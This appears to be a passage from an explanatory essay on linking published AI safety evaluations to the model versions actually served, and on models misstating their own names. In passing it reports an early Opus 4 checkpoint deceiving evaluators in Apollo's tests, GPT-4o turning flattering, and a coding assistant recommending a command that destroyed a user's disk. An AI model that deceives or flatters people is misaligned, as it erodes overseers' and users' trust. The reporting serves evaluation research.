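It is also unclear which version METR tested. Anthropic says that outside evaluators receive different iterations, with or without safety training. It prints METR's findings with the name "[Mythos 5.1]" in square brackets, which normally mark words that an editor has changed. Anthropic also used brackets in Apollo's findings in the Opus 4 card, but there it specified the version, "[the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot]".

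In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it continually changes its models and takes the figures for older ones from recent snapshots, so they may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. A reader measuring how much GPT-5.6 improved on its predecessor should therefore take both figures from the new card, but someone checking what OpenAI knew when it released the predecessor needs the old one.

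OpenAI also ran its tests of forbidden content without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behavior was good enough. Customers normally get the model with those safeguards, so they would probably see fewer harmful answers than the scores suggest.

Outside testers leave out details too. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails on advanced bioengineering knowledge. The model scored 68.3%, compared with 59.7% for GPT-5.5, but the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes the reasoning level as unspecified. If GPT-5.5 ran at a lower level, some of the improvement came from the setting.

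A system card can also include results from the wrong system. In April 2026, a day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had credited to that model but that came from Claude Opus 4.6. It also corrected the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where it had reported concerns that applied to an earlier version of the safeguards. In September, OpenAI (2026) revised the health scores of GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the original tests wrongly. Public changelogs list all three corrections, but people who downloaded the first versions may never see them.

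Testing the public product after release doesn't always solve the problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments, and that Claude Opus 4.8 took over those tasks partway through. The evaluators reported separate results for the tasks Fable completed alone, but these describe Fable only on tasks that didn't trigger its safeguards, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

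### Scoring nine providers

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether published evaluations could be traced to the systems in use. They scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions about matters such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety evaluations. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access, and the other checked whether the evidence justified the scores. They collected more than 270 pieces of evidence.

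The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta scored 8.

| What the company does | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes safety measurements as numbers | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
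| Documents an identifier that customers can pin | 5 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even this disclosure partial, because some of its danger scores come from other internal versions. The table suggests that the companies do test their models, but they rarely publish how the tested versions relate to the system that customers use.

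A company can score well overall without providing that link. OpenAI came first but got no points on the three questions about whether a company names the snapshot it evaluated, lets outsiders verify it and ties its policy to a version. Those questions are worth only 3 of the 37 points, so the total is a poor guide to whether a particular safety result applies to a particular product.

The scorecard also relied on a single scorer, so nobody knows how closely a second would have agreed. A zero means that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence, so the company may do better in private. Meta's API had a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what they could inspect.

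The paper also contains some slips. It says that four of the nine companies document changes in the behavior of individual versions, but the count beside that statement is three. It gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, although Anthropic documents it as a fixed snapshot. It calculates the 44.4% average as if every company could earn 37 points, but Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 because they had no comparable chatbot to score. Averaging the companies' individual percentages gives 45.0%, and ranking by those percentages puts Cohere narrowly ahead of OpenAI.

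None of these slips affects the two zeros at the bottom of the table. For every question that all nine companies failed, Abraham and Bucknall searched documents and archived pages for a counterexample. They could have missed one, but a company that had built a way for outsiders to verify its models would have had good reason to publicize it.

### Tracing GPT-5 from its safety report to its API

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to show where it becomes unclear whether test results apply to the model in use. An auditor might want to know, for example, whether the published safety scores apply to the model that a hospital uses through the API.

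1. The auditor finds the scores in OpenAI's system card. They belong to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which OpenAI describes as the successors to o3 and GPT-4o.
2. The auditor looks for those models in the API and finds a dated snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card doesn't say which snapshot produced the scores. The date matches GPT-5's launch, so the auditor could make a reasonable guess, but can't confirm it.
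3. The auditor sends a request and gets back the name of the model that answered. OpenAI supplies that name itself, and outsiders have no way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the tests.
4. The auditor checks which rules applied to the tested model. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so they don't show which revision applied during the tests.
5. The auditor considers repeating the tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service to benchmark competing systems. This might not stop a neutral auditor, but it could discourage one who also works for a rival.

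OpenAI could fix the second step by adding the snapshot's identifier to the card. The third step needs technical evidence, such as a content hash or a signed statement from secure hardware. Even without such evidence, repeating the tests would show how the current system behaves.

Six of the nine companies either limit benchmarking explicitly or forbid competing uses in terms broad enough to cover it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and benchmarking was one of its concerns, according to press reports.

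A regulator that approves an AI system before release needs a reliable way to link it to the system later in use. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that without one, the regulator must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later use as possibly involving an uncertified system. They cite the investigations that followed reports in late December 2025 that Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. It remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem, so testing the current Grok may not show what went wrong with the earlier one.

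### Is a near-final checkpoint close enough?

Developers can reasonably reply that small changes late in training seldom matter. *Scope of testing*, part of OpenAI's system card for the reasoning model o1, lists both a near-final checkpoint and the version released on December 5, 2024. The later training improved formatting and instruction following, while the base model stayed the same. OpenAI decided that its earlier tests for severe risks still applied. Repeating months of expert interviews after every small adjustment would be expensive and probably reveal little.

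This argument is strongest for knowledge. A model learns most of what it knows about viruses before the final adjustments, so a late change in formatting is unlikely to make it an expert. The argument is weaker for long tasks, where a model that follows instructions better may also finish more of the harmful work, so the near-final version's score could be too low.

A shared base model gives little assurance that a checkpoint and the release behave alike, especially in refusing, flattering or deceiving. Opus 4's compliance with harmful system prompts changed drastically during fine-tuning, and GPT-4o became flattering in a single update.

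When a manufacturer alters a tablet after its clinical trials, drug regulators may accept a smaller study showing that the body absorbs both versions similarly. Typically, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of average absorption must lie between 80% and 125%. Merck ran this kind of study on the new Levothyrox. The manufacturer must show that the difference is small, and failing to find a difference in a small study isn't enough.

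AI developers could adopt the same rule. Suppose a checkpoint and the released model both refuse 95% of dangerous requests in a test, and the developer decided beforehand that a difference of 2 percentage points would be acceptable. With n requests for each version, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends on either side by about

1.645 × √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / n)

With 200 requests this is 3.6 points, so the true difference could easily exceed the limit even though the scores are identical. With 1,000 requests it is 1.6 points, and the developer could fairly call the refusal rates equivalent on that kind of request.

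Two tablets that put the same amount of the same hormone into the blood will usually have the same effects, but no single measurement covers all of an AI model's behavior. A developer would therefore need a separate comparison for each important claim, under the prompts, settings and safeguards that customers will get.

Measuring rare behavior takes many more runs than detecting a large change in common behavior. If a model never deceives anyone in 300 runs, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 1%, since the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The early checkpoint of Opus 4 deceived so often in Apollo's tests that a modest number of runs on the final model would probably have shown whether Anthropic's changes had worked.

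## Models that misstate their own identity

A model can easily give the wrong name when asked what it is, even if the service is running the model it advertises. Its answer therefore doesn't prove that the service is running the wrong model, though some users who suspect this treat it as proof.

### Where a model gets its name

A language model can give its name only if the name is in the text it receives, such as a system prompt, or if training has made that name a likely answer. Anthropic's app puts the name in the system prompt. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API, without that prompt, it answered only that it was Claude, created by Anthropic.

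Variengien (2026, *LLMs don't know who they are*) also found that the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, identified their family but not their tier or version. Web access and tools for testing their own abilities barely changed their guesses. When a guess did change, it was mostly because the model worked out when its training data ended and assumed it must be a later model.

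Models have trouble stating their own version because most of their training text is older than their name. In *Gpt5-nano API model keeps telling it's GPT4*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked why gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07 keeps calling itself GPT-4. Another user replied that the model had learned about the world well before OpenAI named particular models, and advised putting the model's name in the instructions.

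A model may also call itself by the name of another company's product. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the assistant as a character that a model learns from its training text and that later training refines. If the later training doesn't firmly attach a name to this character, the model is likely to give the name of a famous assistant, which for a long time was ChatGPT. A reader commenting on *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey, wrote that some models trained on text from before 2022 call themselves Siri or Alexa.

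Another possible cause is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Some Kimi models call themselves Claude, which fits the accusation. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes calls itself DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, and it is very unlikely that Anthropic trained it on DeepSeek's answers. A simpler explanation is that Chinese text about AI often mentions DeepSeek.

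Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tried to separate these causes. They found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, then compared how the models wrote, including how often they used different parts of speech. The writing differed, so they concluded that the models were hallucinating and were not copies of one another. This is reasonable evidence against simple relabeling, but it doesn't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers could still write differently from ChatGPT.

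### How often models give the wrong name

The 2026 survey tested 102 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Each model received 32 different prompts, including "What is your name?", "hi" and Chinese translations. With repeats, each model received 56 requests, all without a system prompt. The survey left out another 25 models because every available host added hidden instructions, which might have supplied a name.

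More than a third of the models named a different model at least once. The post gives the number as both 36 and 38, but 38 is probably right, since the post also counts 64 models that were always consistent. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, 77%, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 39% and Step 3.5 Flash with 27%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave wrong names only in Chinese, answering "ChatGPT" to one question and "DeepSeek" to another.

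These rates include wrong names in a model's written reasoning, which users may never see. The survey also searched for names by keyword, so it could have counted some mentions of other models that weren't claims about identity.

The share of models that err "at least once" depends heavily on how many times someone asks. If a model gives a wrong name with probability p each time, the chance of at least one wrong name in n answers is

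1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that errs in 1% of its answers has a 43% chance of giving at least one wrong name in 56 answers and a 96% chance in 320. A later survey asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The higher percentage in the later survey therefore doesn't show that the problem had become worse.

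About 8% of all answers in the later survey contained a wrong name, so a minority of models must account for most of the errors. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but these included more than a dozen different identities.

Indirect questions produce more errors. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 models with 12 prompts, one of which asks how a museum exhibit about the model would name its developer. It followed evasive answers with up to three increasingly direct questions. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations. The wrong claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

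The rate in this test fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Developers can probably correct much of the problem with training, though Krishna and Jain didn't establish what had changed between versions. Another AI model judged all the conversations, and when Krishna and Jain checked a sample, they found some of its verdicts inconsistent.

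Grok-4.1-fast had a misidentification rate near zero, but this may not reflect its training. Krishna and Jain tested it through OpenRouter, and the survey of 102 models had excluded Grok 4.1 because every OpenRouter host added hidden instructions. If those instructions included the model's name, the test partly measured whether Grok could repeat it.

### The same model at different hosts

The later survey also compared Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 across hosts. Each model gave wrong names at about the same rate through Anthropic's own API, OpenRouter and Amazon's Bedrock. On Google's Vertex service, Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often (p < 0.01). Sonnet 4.6 gave them less often there, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17).

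The Opus result is weak evidence that Vertex served a different system. Comparing three other routes with Anthropic's API for two models takes six tests. If no host differed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.01 would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Opus 4.8 also gave wrong names only in Chinese, so the difference may come from a handful of questions, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence about how a model responds to other questions.

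Even a real difference wouldn't show that Google had changed the weights. Serving software could shift the probabilities slightly, which might be enough to change the name the model gives if two names were almost equally likely.

### When another model's name may not be a mistake

*Some models don't identify with their official name* objects to calling all these answers "identity confusion", because AI identities are complex and varied. It says that a persona that moves easily between models arguably has a valid claim to be itself on another model's weights, and that an identity closely tied to its original weights has a weaker claim. The later survey places a model that infers it is Claude from Claude-like training data somewhere in between.

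*does distilling claude carry the persona with it* describes an experiment on whether models behave more like Claude when told in one line of the system prompt that they are Claude. With that line, GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, gave uncensored answers to 85% of questions on sensitive Chinese topics, up from 17%, and used more of Claude's typical phrases. Kimi K3's style barely changed. It introduced honest answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you" 11% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

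Kimi K3 therefore sometimes called itself Claude without having picked up this part of Claude's voice. The weights and the rest of the configuration matter more than the persona when attributing a test result, so a safety test of Kimi would not be a test of Claude even if both had the same character.

### The Antigravity dispute

Google's programming tool Antigravity lets customers choose Gemini or Claude models. In January 2026, a customer who had chosen Claude Opus 4.5 thought the answers were too poor for Opus and asked which model was responding. According to the customer's forum post, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the answer was Claude Sonnet 4, with the identifier claude-sonnet-4-20250514.

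Other customers reported similar answers. In *The model list in Antigravity is misleading*, a user accuses Google of "outright deception" because Gemini 3 Pro called itself Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4.5 called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A post titled *PSA* reports that the model "confessed" and urges customers to request refunds. A customer in *Model Mismatch* writes that the model "admitted" being a Gemini model. At least one person posted in several of these threads, so the reports are not all independent.

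Google's staff replied that the model selected in the menu handles the customer's request and that the wrong names were hallucinations. Outsiders can't confirm this, and some unofficial resellers probably do sell one model as another. The customers' question was therefore reasonable, but their evidence was much weaker than they believed.

Models can learn exact identifiers from public code and documentation, so the customer with Opus 4.5 was wrong to argue that a model guessing from its training data might say "Claude" but wouldn't produce an exact identifier. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that Kimi K3 could give claude-opus-4-5-20251101 as its own identifier when given the start of its answer.

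The exact identifier may even be evidence against a swap. A model's training text mostly predates its release, so the real Sonnet 4 would have had little chance to learn its own identifier. Opus 4.5 came out six months later, so the identifier could have appeared many times in its training text. This reasoning fails if Antigravity's system prompt, which the customer couldn't see, contained the identifier.

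A model with a strong tendency to give one wrong name will give it repeatedly, as the Kimi models did with Claude. Hallucinations can therefore be the same across users and sessions, as these answers were, although customers also argued that hallucinations would vary.

In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a customer tried to identify the models by asking when their training data ended. The supposed Claude models in Antigravity gave April 2024, while Sonnet 4.5 gave January 2025 through Anthropic's tool. But one of the Antigravity models also gave the correct electoral vote count from the November 2024 US election. Unless it had looked up the result or had it in its instructions, its training data can't have ended in April, so the date it gave was poor evidence that an older model was responding.

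When the same customer asked Gemini 3 Flash for an explanation, the answer described a "Broker" that sent requests to a pool called PLACEHOLDER_M18. The customer argued that a model couldn't invent such details and reported finding matching information in the program's network traffic, so the label may have been real. But software often uses internal labels for models, so the label alone doesn't show that requests went to the wrong model.

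Some evidence came from customers' accounts rather than from what the models wrote. Customers saw their Gemini allowance shrink while they had Claude selected. Google explained that Antigravity uses Gemini for background jobs, such as indexing code, whichever model the customer chooses. The usage figures are therefore evidence that a Gemini model did some work, but not that it wrote the answers. Google didn't explain why the hasAnthropicModelAccess setting was "false" in one customer's account.

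That customer later linked the suspected routing to a serious loss. Antigravity's "Claude Opus 4.6" had recommended a command while helping to move a Linux installation, and it deleted a 168 GB virtual disk. When the customer asked Opus 4.6 elsewhere what the command does, it warned that the command destroys data, but asking directly makes a warning much more likely. The customer acknowledged that the real Opus might have been running in Antigravity with different instructions, and the comparison can't show whether it was.

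People may trust a model's other answers less when it gets its own name wrong. Li and colleagues surveyed 208 people, whose stated trust fell more after wrong self-descriptions than after logical errors. The participants rated described situations, so the survey doesn't show how much their use of a model would change.

### What a self-description can show

The value of an answer depends on how much more likely it is from one model than from another. Suppose a customer has selected Opus and it calls itself Sonnet. The odds that the service swapped the models are

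odds after the answer = odds before × P("Sonnet" | Sonnet) / P("Sonnet" | Opus)

Suppose Sonnet calls itself Sonnet 90% of the time and Opus calls itself Sonnet 60% of the time. The answer "Sonnet" is then only 1.5 times as likely from Sonnet as from Opus, so a customer who saw a 2% chance that Sonnet had replaced Opus should raise it to only about 3%. If Opus almost never called itself Sonnet under the same instructions, the same answer would be strong evidence of a swap. Customers would need to measure how often Opus does this on a copy they trust. The Claude app is a poor comparison because its system prompt includes the model's name.

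A correct name is also weak evidence of a model's identity, because a dishonest reseller could easily supply it with one line in a system prompt. In the persona experiment, models accepted a false name at least 90% of the time in 29 of 38 combinations of model and name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the name Kimi in all ten runs.

A model's claim to be another model can also be unreliable because the question can suggest the answer. In the later survey, some models answered yes when asked "Are you Qwen?" or a similar question, even though the name wasn't theirs. More models accepted Qwen than any other name, and almost none agreed that they were Llama or Mistral.

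A change in the pattern of answers can be informative if the question and settings stay the same. On July 17, 2026, Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs. On July 20, the same endpoint answered "Kimi" in all ten runs, and the experimenters found no claims to be Claude in 40 answers across four conditions. If the model had still been calling itself Claude 40% of the time, the probability of ten correct answers in a row would have been 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

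Ten runs are too few to measure the original rate precisely, but the additional answers make chance an unlikely explanation. The experimenters suspected that Moonshot had made a fix, but the names alone aren't enough to determine what changed.

Wrong names can also help date a model's training data. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) uses questions about dates and identity to estimate when companies trained their models. A model that names a recent product without help must have learned from text that mentions it, even if it wrongly claims the name as its own.

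### Altered version numbers in transcripts

A model with outdated knowledge of model names can also wrongly correct the names other people use. In the Antigravity thread that accused Google of deception, the user had asked for a program that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model replied that version 2.5 did not exist and that the user probably meant 2.0.

A developer describes a less visible version of this error in *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a post on Google's forum. The developer used the model to remove filler words and fix punctuation in speech transcripts, but it also changed "Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" and "Opus 4" to "Opus 3". The developer tried three versions of the instructions, including one that told the model to leave "Sonnet 5" alone, but it complied only about one time in three.

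This is one person's report about one small model, and nobody appears to have measured how common the error is. A familiar name replaced a less familiar one, as in the hearing experiments with drug names.

The altered names are hard to notice because they belong to real models. If a team discussed a safety problem found in Opus 4, the problem could end up listed under Opus 3 in the minutes, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. Keeping the recording or the raw transcript would let someone check, and a simple program could flag any number that changed during the cleanup.

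## From a mistaken identity to a mistaken conclusion

A wrong model name in the minutes of a meeting does no harm until somebody draws a conclusion from it. The conclusion usually depends on a short inference that people rarely write out:

1. Somebody tested M and found that it had property P.
2. This system is M.
3. Therefore, this system has property P.

A test may show that model M refuses dangerous requests or summarizes contracts accurately. Someone may then reason that this system is M, so it does the same. The inference works only if "M" refers to the same configuration in both premises. If the name now leads to a different configuration from the one tested, both premises can sound true while the conclusion is false. Reviewers often question the test, for example by asking whether it had enough prompts, but they seldom question whether "this system is M", because the matching name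 seems to settle it.

Evaluators usually notice the problem when a replication fails. For example, one group may report that a model resists a certain attack, and a month later another group gets the attack to work through the same endpoint. The second group may accuse the first of sloppy work, although both could be right about the system they tested. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this problem especially serious in research on hacking, weapons and mental health, where independent replication is an important safeguard.

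An operator can mistakenly apply an earlier approval to a system that nobody has approved. Suppose a company tested deepseek-v4-flash in June 2026 and chose it for customer service. By mid-September, DeepSeek had twice replaced the model behind that identifier, but the identifier in the company's approval file would still have matched the one in its software. The newer models did better on command-line work, but that is little evidence of whether they would reveal one customer's details to another. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the EU's AI Act assumes that an audit stays informative until someone declares a change, but a silent update happens without any such declaration.

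Users tend to blame whatever name they can see. In spring 2026, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD posted that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic later traced complaints like this to its coding products and said the API was unaffected. If that explains the director's experience, a company that stopped using Claude through the API because of the post would have been reacting to a fault the API didn't have.

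### When a different system is close enough

It is reasonable to object that the two systems don't have to be identical. Providers replace servers all the time, and nobody thinks that every replacement cancels every earlier test. The conclusion needs only a weaker second premise:

1. Configuration s₁ had property P.
2. Configuration s₂ does not differ from s₁ in any way that affects P.
3. Therefore, s₂ has property P.

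This objection is correct, and many old results still hold because of it. But a matching name is no longer enough to support the second premise, so someone has to show that the premise is true. How hard this is depends on P. Whether a model refuses dangerous requests can depend on the weights, system prompt, filters and routing, while whether it answers within two seconds depends heavily on the hardware and on how many other people are using it.

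One can support the premise by testing P again on the current system, or by finding out what changed and explaining why it can't affect P. For example, when OpenAI fixed the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol, it had good reason to ask only customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

Such explanations can be wrong even when they come from the people who know the system best. The bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning came from a change meant only to make resuming an idle session cheaper and faster. The change passed several human and automated code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. The engineers presumably thought the change would hardly affect the quality of Claude's work.

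The newsletter tairc suggests that every evaluation has a "half-life", which depends on how often the system changes and how much harm an outdated result could do. A result for a pinned snapshot with a fixed prompt might stay useful much longer than one for a chatbot with live search. The comparison with radioactive decay is imperfect, because an evaluation can be accurate for a year and wrong the next morning. tairc therefore recommends testing after known changes and also on a schedule, which could catch silent updates.

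### A fall in refusals from 95% to 90%

Suppose a tester sends 200 dangerous requests to a model in May, and it refuses 190 (95%). In September, a colleague repeats the test under the same model name and gets 180 refusals (90%). The colleague could easily report that the model has become less safe.

Combining the two tests gives 370 refusals out of 400, or 92.5%. The usual test statistic divides the difference by the standard error we would expect if the true rate had stayed the same:

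z = (0.95 − 0.90) / √(0.925 × 0.075 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.9

If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. That just misses the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 0 to 10 percentage points.

Reporting that nothing had changed would also be a mistake. If the true rate had fallen from 95% to 90%, two tests of this size would reach the threshold only about half the time. The tester would need about 430 requests in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

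The totals leave out useful information if both tests used the same 200 requests. Suppose the ten requests that got past the model in May did so again in September, along with ten new ones. Ten results changed, all in the same direction, which chance would produce only about 0.2% of the time. Suppose instead that in September the model refused all ten requests that had succeeded in May but answered 20 others. Thirty results changed, 20 in one direction and ten in the other, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, but the first is much stronger evidence of a change.

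Ruling out chance doesn't show that the model changed, because the colleague may have tested it differently. Perhaps the September test counted "I can't help with that, but in general..." as an answer, while the May test counted it as a refusal. Many testers use another AI model to score the answers, and if they call it by an alias, the scorer may have changed between May and September too.

Different records help to test each explanation.

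| Record or check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The result for each request | Whether chance is a likely explanation |
| The full answers from both tests, scored again by one scorer | A change in the scoring |
| The exact prompts, system prompt and settings | A change in how the testers asked |
| The identifier, host and date | A change that the provider documented |
| A new run of the May snapshot | Whether the fall is specific to the newer snapshot |

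The last check is especially useful. If the colleague runs the May snapshot in September and it still refuses 95% of the requests, while the current snapshot refuses 90%, the method is unlikely to be the cause. If both refuse 90%, the cause is probably something they share, such as the scoring or a new filter. The colleague would need more than 200 requests to tell these outcomes apart reliably.

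The old snapshot may no longer be available. Of the 15 models listed in the appendix to *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), ten could no longer answer requests by August 17, 2026. Saved data can still reveal problems, however. The study audited seven of its own claims and assumptions and found strong support for only one. It found all the problems without collecting new data.

If the records do point to a changed system, the colleague can report that it refused fewer of these requests. Claiming that the provider deliberately weakened its safeguards would require evidence about what the provider did and why.

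### Real bugs behind complaints about Claude

In late summer 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately degrading its models. *Model output quality* (2025), an incident notice on Anthropic's status page, confirmed that some answers had worsened but attributed this to two bugs. The first affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. The second affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Three days after describing these bugs, Anthropic added that the second had also affected Claude Opus 3.

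Willison (2025) noted that earlier bugs had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Someone who concluded in August that "Claude has got worse" could therefore have encountered any of several faults in different models, or none.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models "as a result of demand or other factors". Outsiders can't verify this. But the bugs can explain a real decline without deliberate degradation, so the decline alone was weak evidence that Anthropic had secretly degraded its models on purpose. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

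A crowd of users can notice a fault that a test misses. Suppose a bug spoils 1% of answers (an invented figure, since Anthropic's notice gave no exact one). A 200-question test would contain about two spoiled answers, which would lower the score by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Among people who send 20 requests a day, 18% would get at least one spoiled answer that day. With enough users, thousands of people could have a genuine complaint.

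The same crowd will also complain when nothing is wrong, because every model sometimes gives bad answers. Axios mentions that users may also have complained in spring 2026 because they had become used to Claude and noticed its flaws more. Dated records could help distinguish this from a bug. Growing familiarity should make people gradually less satisfied, even if the model's answers to a fixed set of questions stay equally good, whereas a bug should make some of those answers worse from a particular date.

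Some users in 2026 suspected that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save money or to free computing power for its new model, Mythos. They were partly right, because Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. It denied that computing constraints or Mythos were the reason, and later said it made the change because long delays had made the program appear frozen. When Axios published its article on April 16, Anthropic hadn't yet publicly explained the bug that discarded reasoning.

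The analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the complaints. Claude answered that Anthropic had reduced the default thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai". Anthropic's later account listed only Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for developers. Claude may have repeated what users were writing online, since a model has no special access to information about how its provider has configured it.

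### New Zealand's thyroxine scare

Complaints can also rise sharply after a change that appears to have been mostly harmless. In June 2007, GlaxoSmithKline began distributing a new formulation of Eltroxin in New Zealand. About 70,000 people there were taking the thyroid hormone thyroxine, and Eltroxin was the only brand of it that the government funded. The hormone still came from the same Austrian factory, but the inactive ingredients were different, and the 100-microgram tablet changed from yellow to white.

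New Zealand received 14 reports of adverse reactions to Eltroxin in the 30 years before the new tablets were introduced, and more than 1,400 in the 18 months after.

Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* reports that New Zealand's medicines regulator had the manufacturer and an independent laboratory test every batch supplied in the country, and the tablets contained the right amount of hormone. Before approving the new tablets, the regulator had reviewed a study in which 36 healthy volunteers took both an older formulation and the new one. All but one of the measures of absorption were within the accepted range of 80% to 125%.

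The exception was the peak level of hormone in the blood, after subtracting what the body makes itself, which had a confidence interval of 77% to 89%. Medsafe accepted this because thyroxine stays in the body for days, so the total amount absorbed matters more than the peak. The interval for the total was 82% to 98%. This is good evidence that the formulations were similar on average, but Medsafe acknowledged that a small number of patients would notice a stronger or weaker effect.

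The study compared the new tablets with a formulation that Medsafe had approved in 1981 and that was still on sale in Europe. Medsafe describes this formulation as "previously" marketed in New Zealand, so it is unclear whether patients were taking it just before the switch. If they weren't, the study didn't directly compare their old tablets with the new ones.

The pattern of reports suggests that publicity played a large part. Of the 294 reports received by July 2008, 251 came after newspapers began covering the change. Auckland, where the news media had paid the story little attention, had about 31% of the population but produced only 16% of the reports. Three regions where local papers covered it extensively had 22% of the population and produced 41% of the reports. People there reported reactions more than three times as often as people in Auckland, although all of them were getting the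 same tablets.

Publicity could have this effect by making people feel ill or blame the tablets for unrelated symptoms, or by prompting them to report real reactions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, argue for the second explanation, since patients and doctors normally report very few adverse reactions. They are probably right that 14 reports in 30 years was far too few. But a higher rate of reporting doesn't show that the new tablets caused the symptoms.

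MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that reports also rose significantly after television coverage of a later switch to a generic antidepressant. Both explanations predict such a rise, so it doesn't settle the argument.

Blood tests could have helped, because they show whether a patient is getting too much or too little hormone. A patient with eye pain and normal hormone levels probably didn't need a different dose. But Medsafe said in its *Media statement* during the scare that most reports included no blood test results. The missing results were a little like the unsaved answers in the refusal test, because without them, a total can't show which explanation fits each case.

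Eltroxin led to the opposite mistake in Israel, where its composition changed in February 2011. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* (Schwartzberg, Berkovitch and colleagues, 2017) describes how health workers heard of adverse events, mostly signs of an underactive or overactive thyroid, but didn't attribute them to the new formulation because they didn't know about it. By January 2012, the Ministry of Health had received 800 reports. The case also attracted intense media coverage, so the number of reports is no better a measure of harm than New Zealand's. But doctors who don't know that a product has changed are unlikely to consider the change as a cause.

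### Research papers that omit the version

Readers can check whether a finding applies to their system only if the author recorded which system produced it. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. They used an AI model to extract the model names from each paper, and the extraction was 94.6% accurate in a sample they checked by hand. Of 56,359 mentions of closed models (those whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, only 14% gave an exact snapshot.

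In medicine, estimates of how many studies identify the model version differ greatly depending on what counts as a version. Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies published up to October 2023 and found that 136 gave too little information to identify the version. *Examining the Role of Large Language Models in Orthopedics* reports that 48 of 68 studies, or 71%, specified the version. But that review counted "GPT-4" as a version, although OpenAI had released several snapshots of it.

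When a study omits the model's version, the date of use can sometimes identify it, as with deepseek-chat, though not with ChatGPT. Only 54 of the 137 health studies gave the date when researchers questioned the chatbot.

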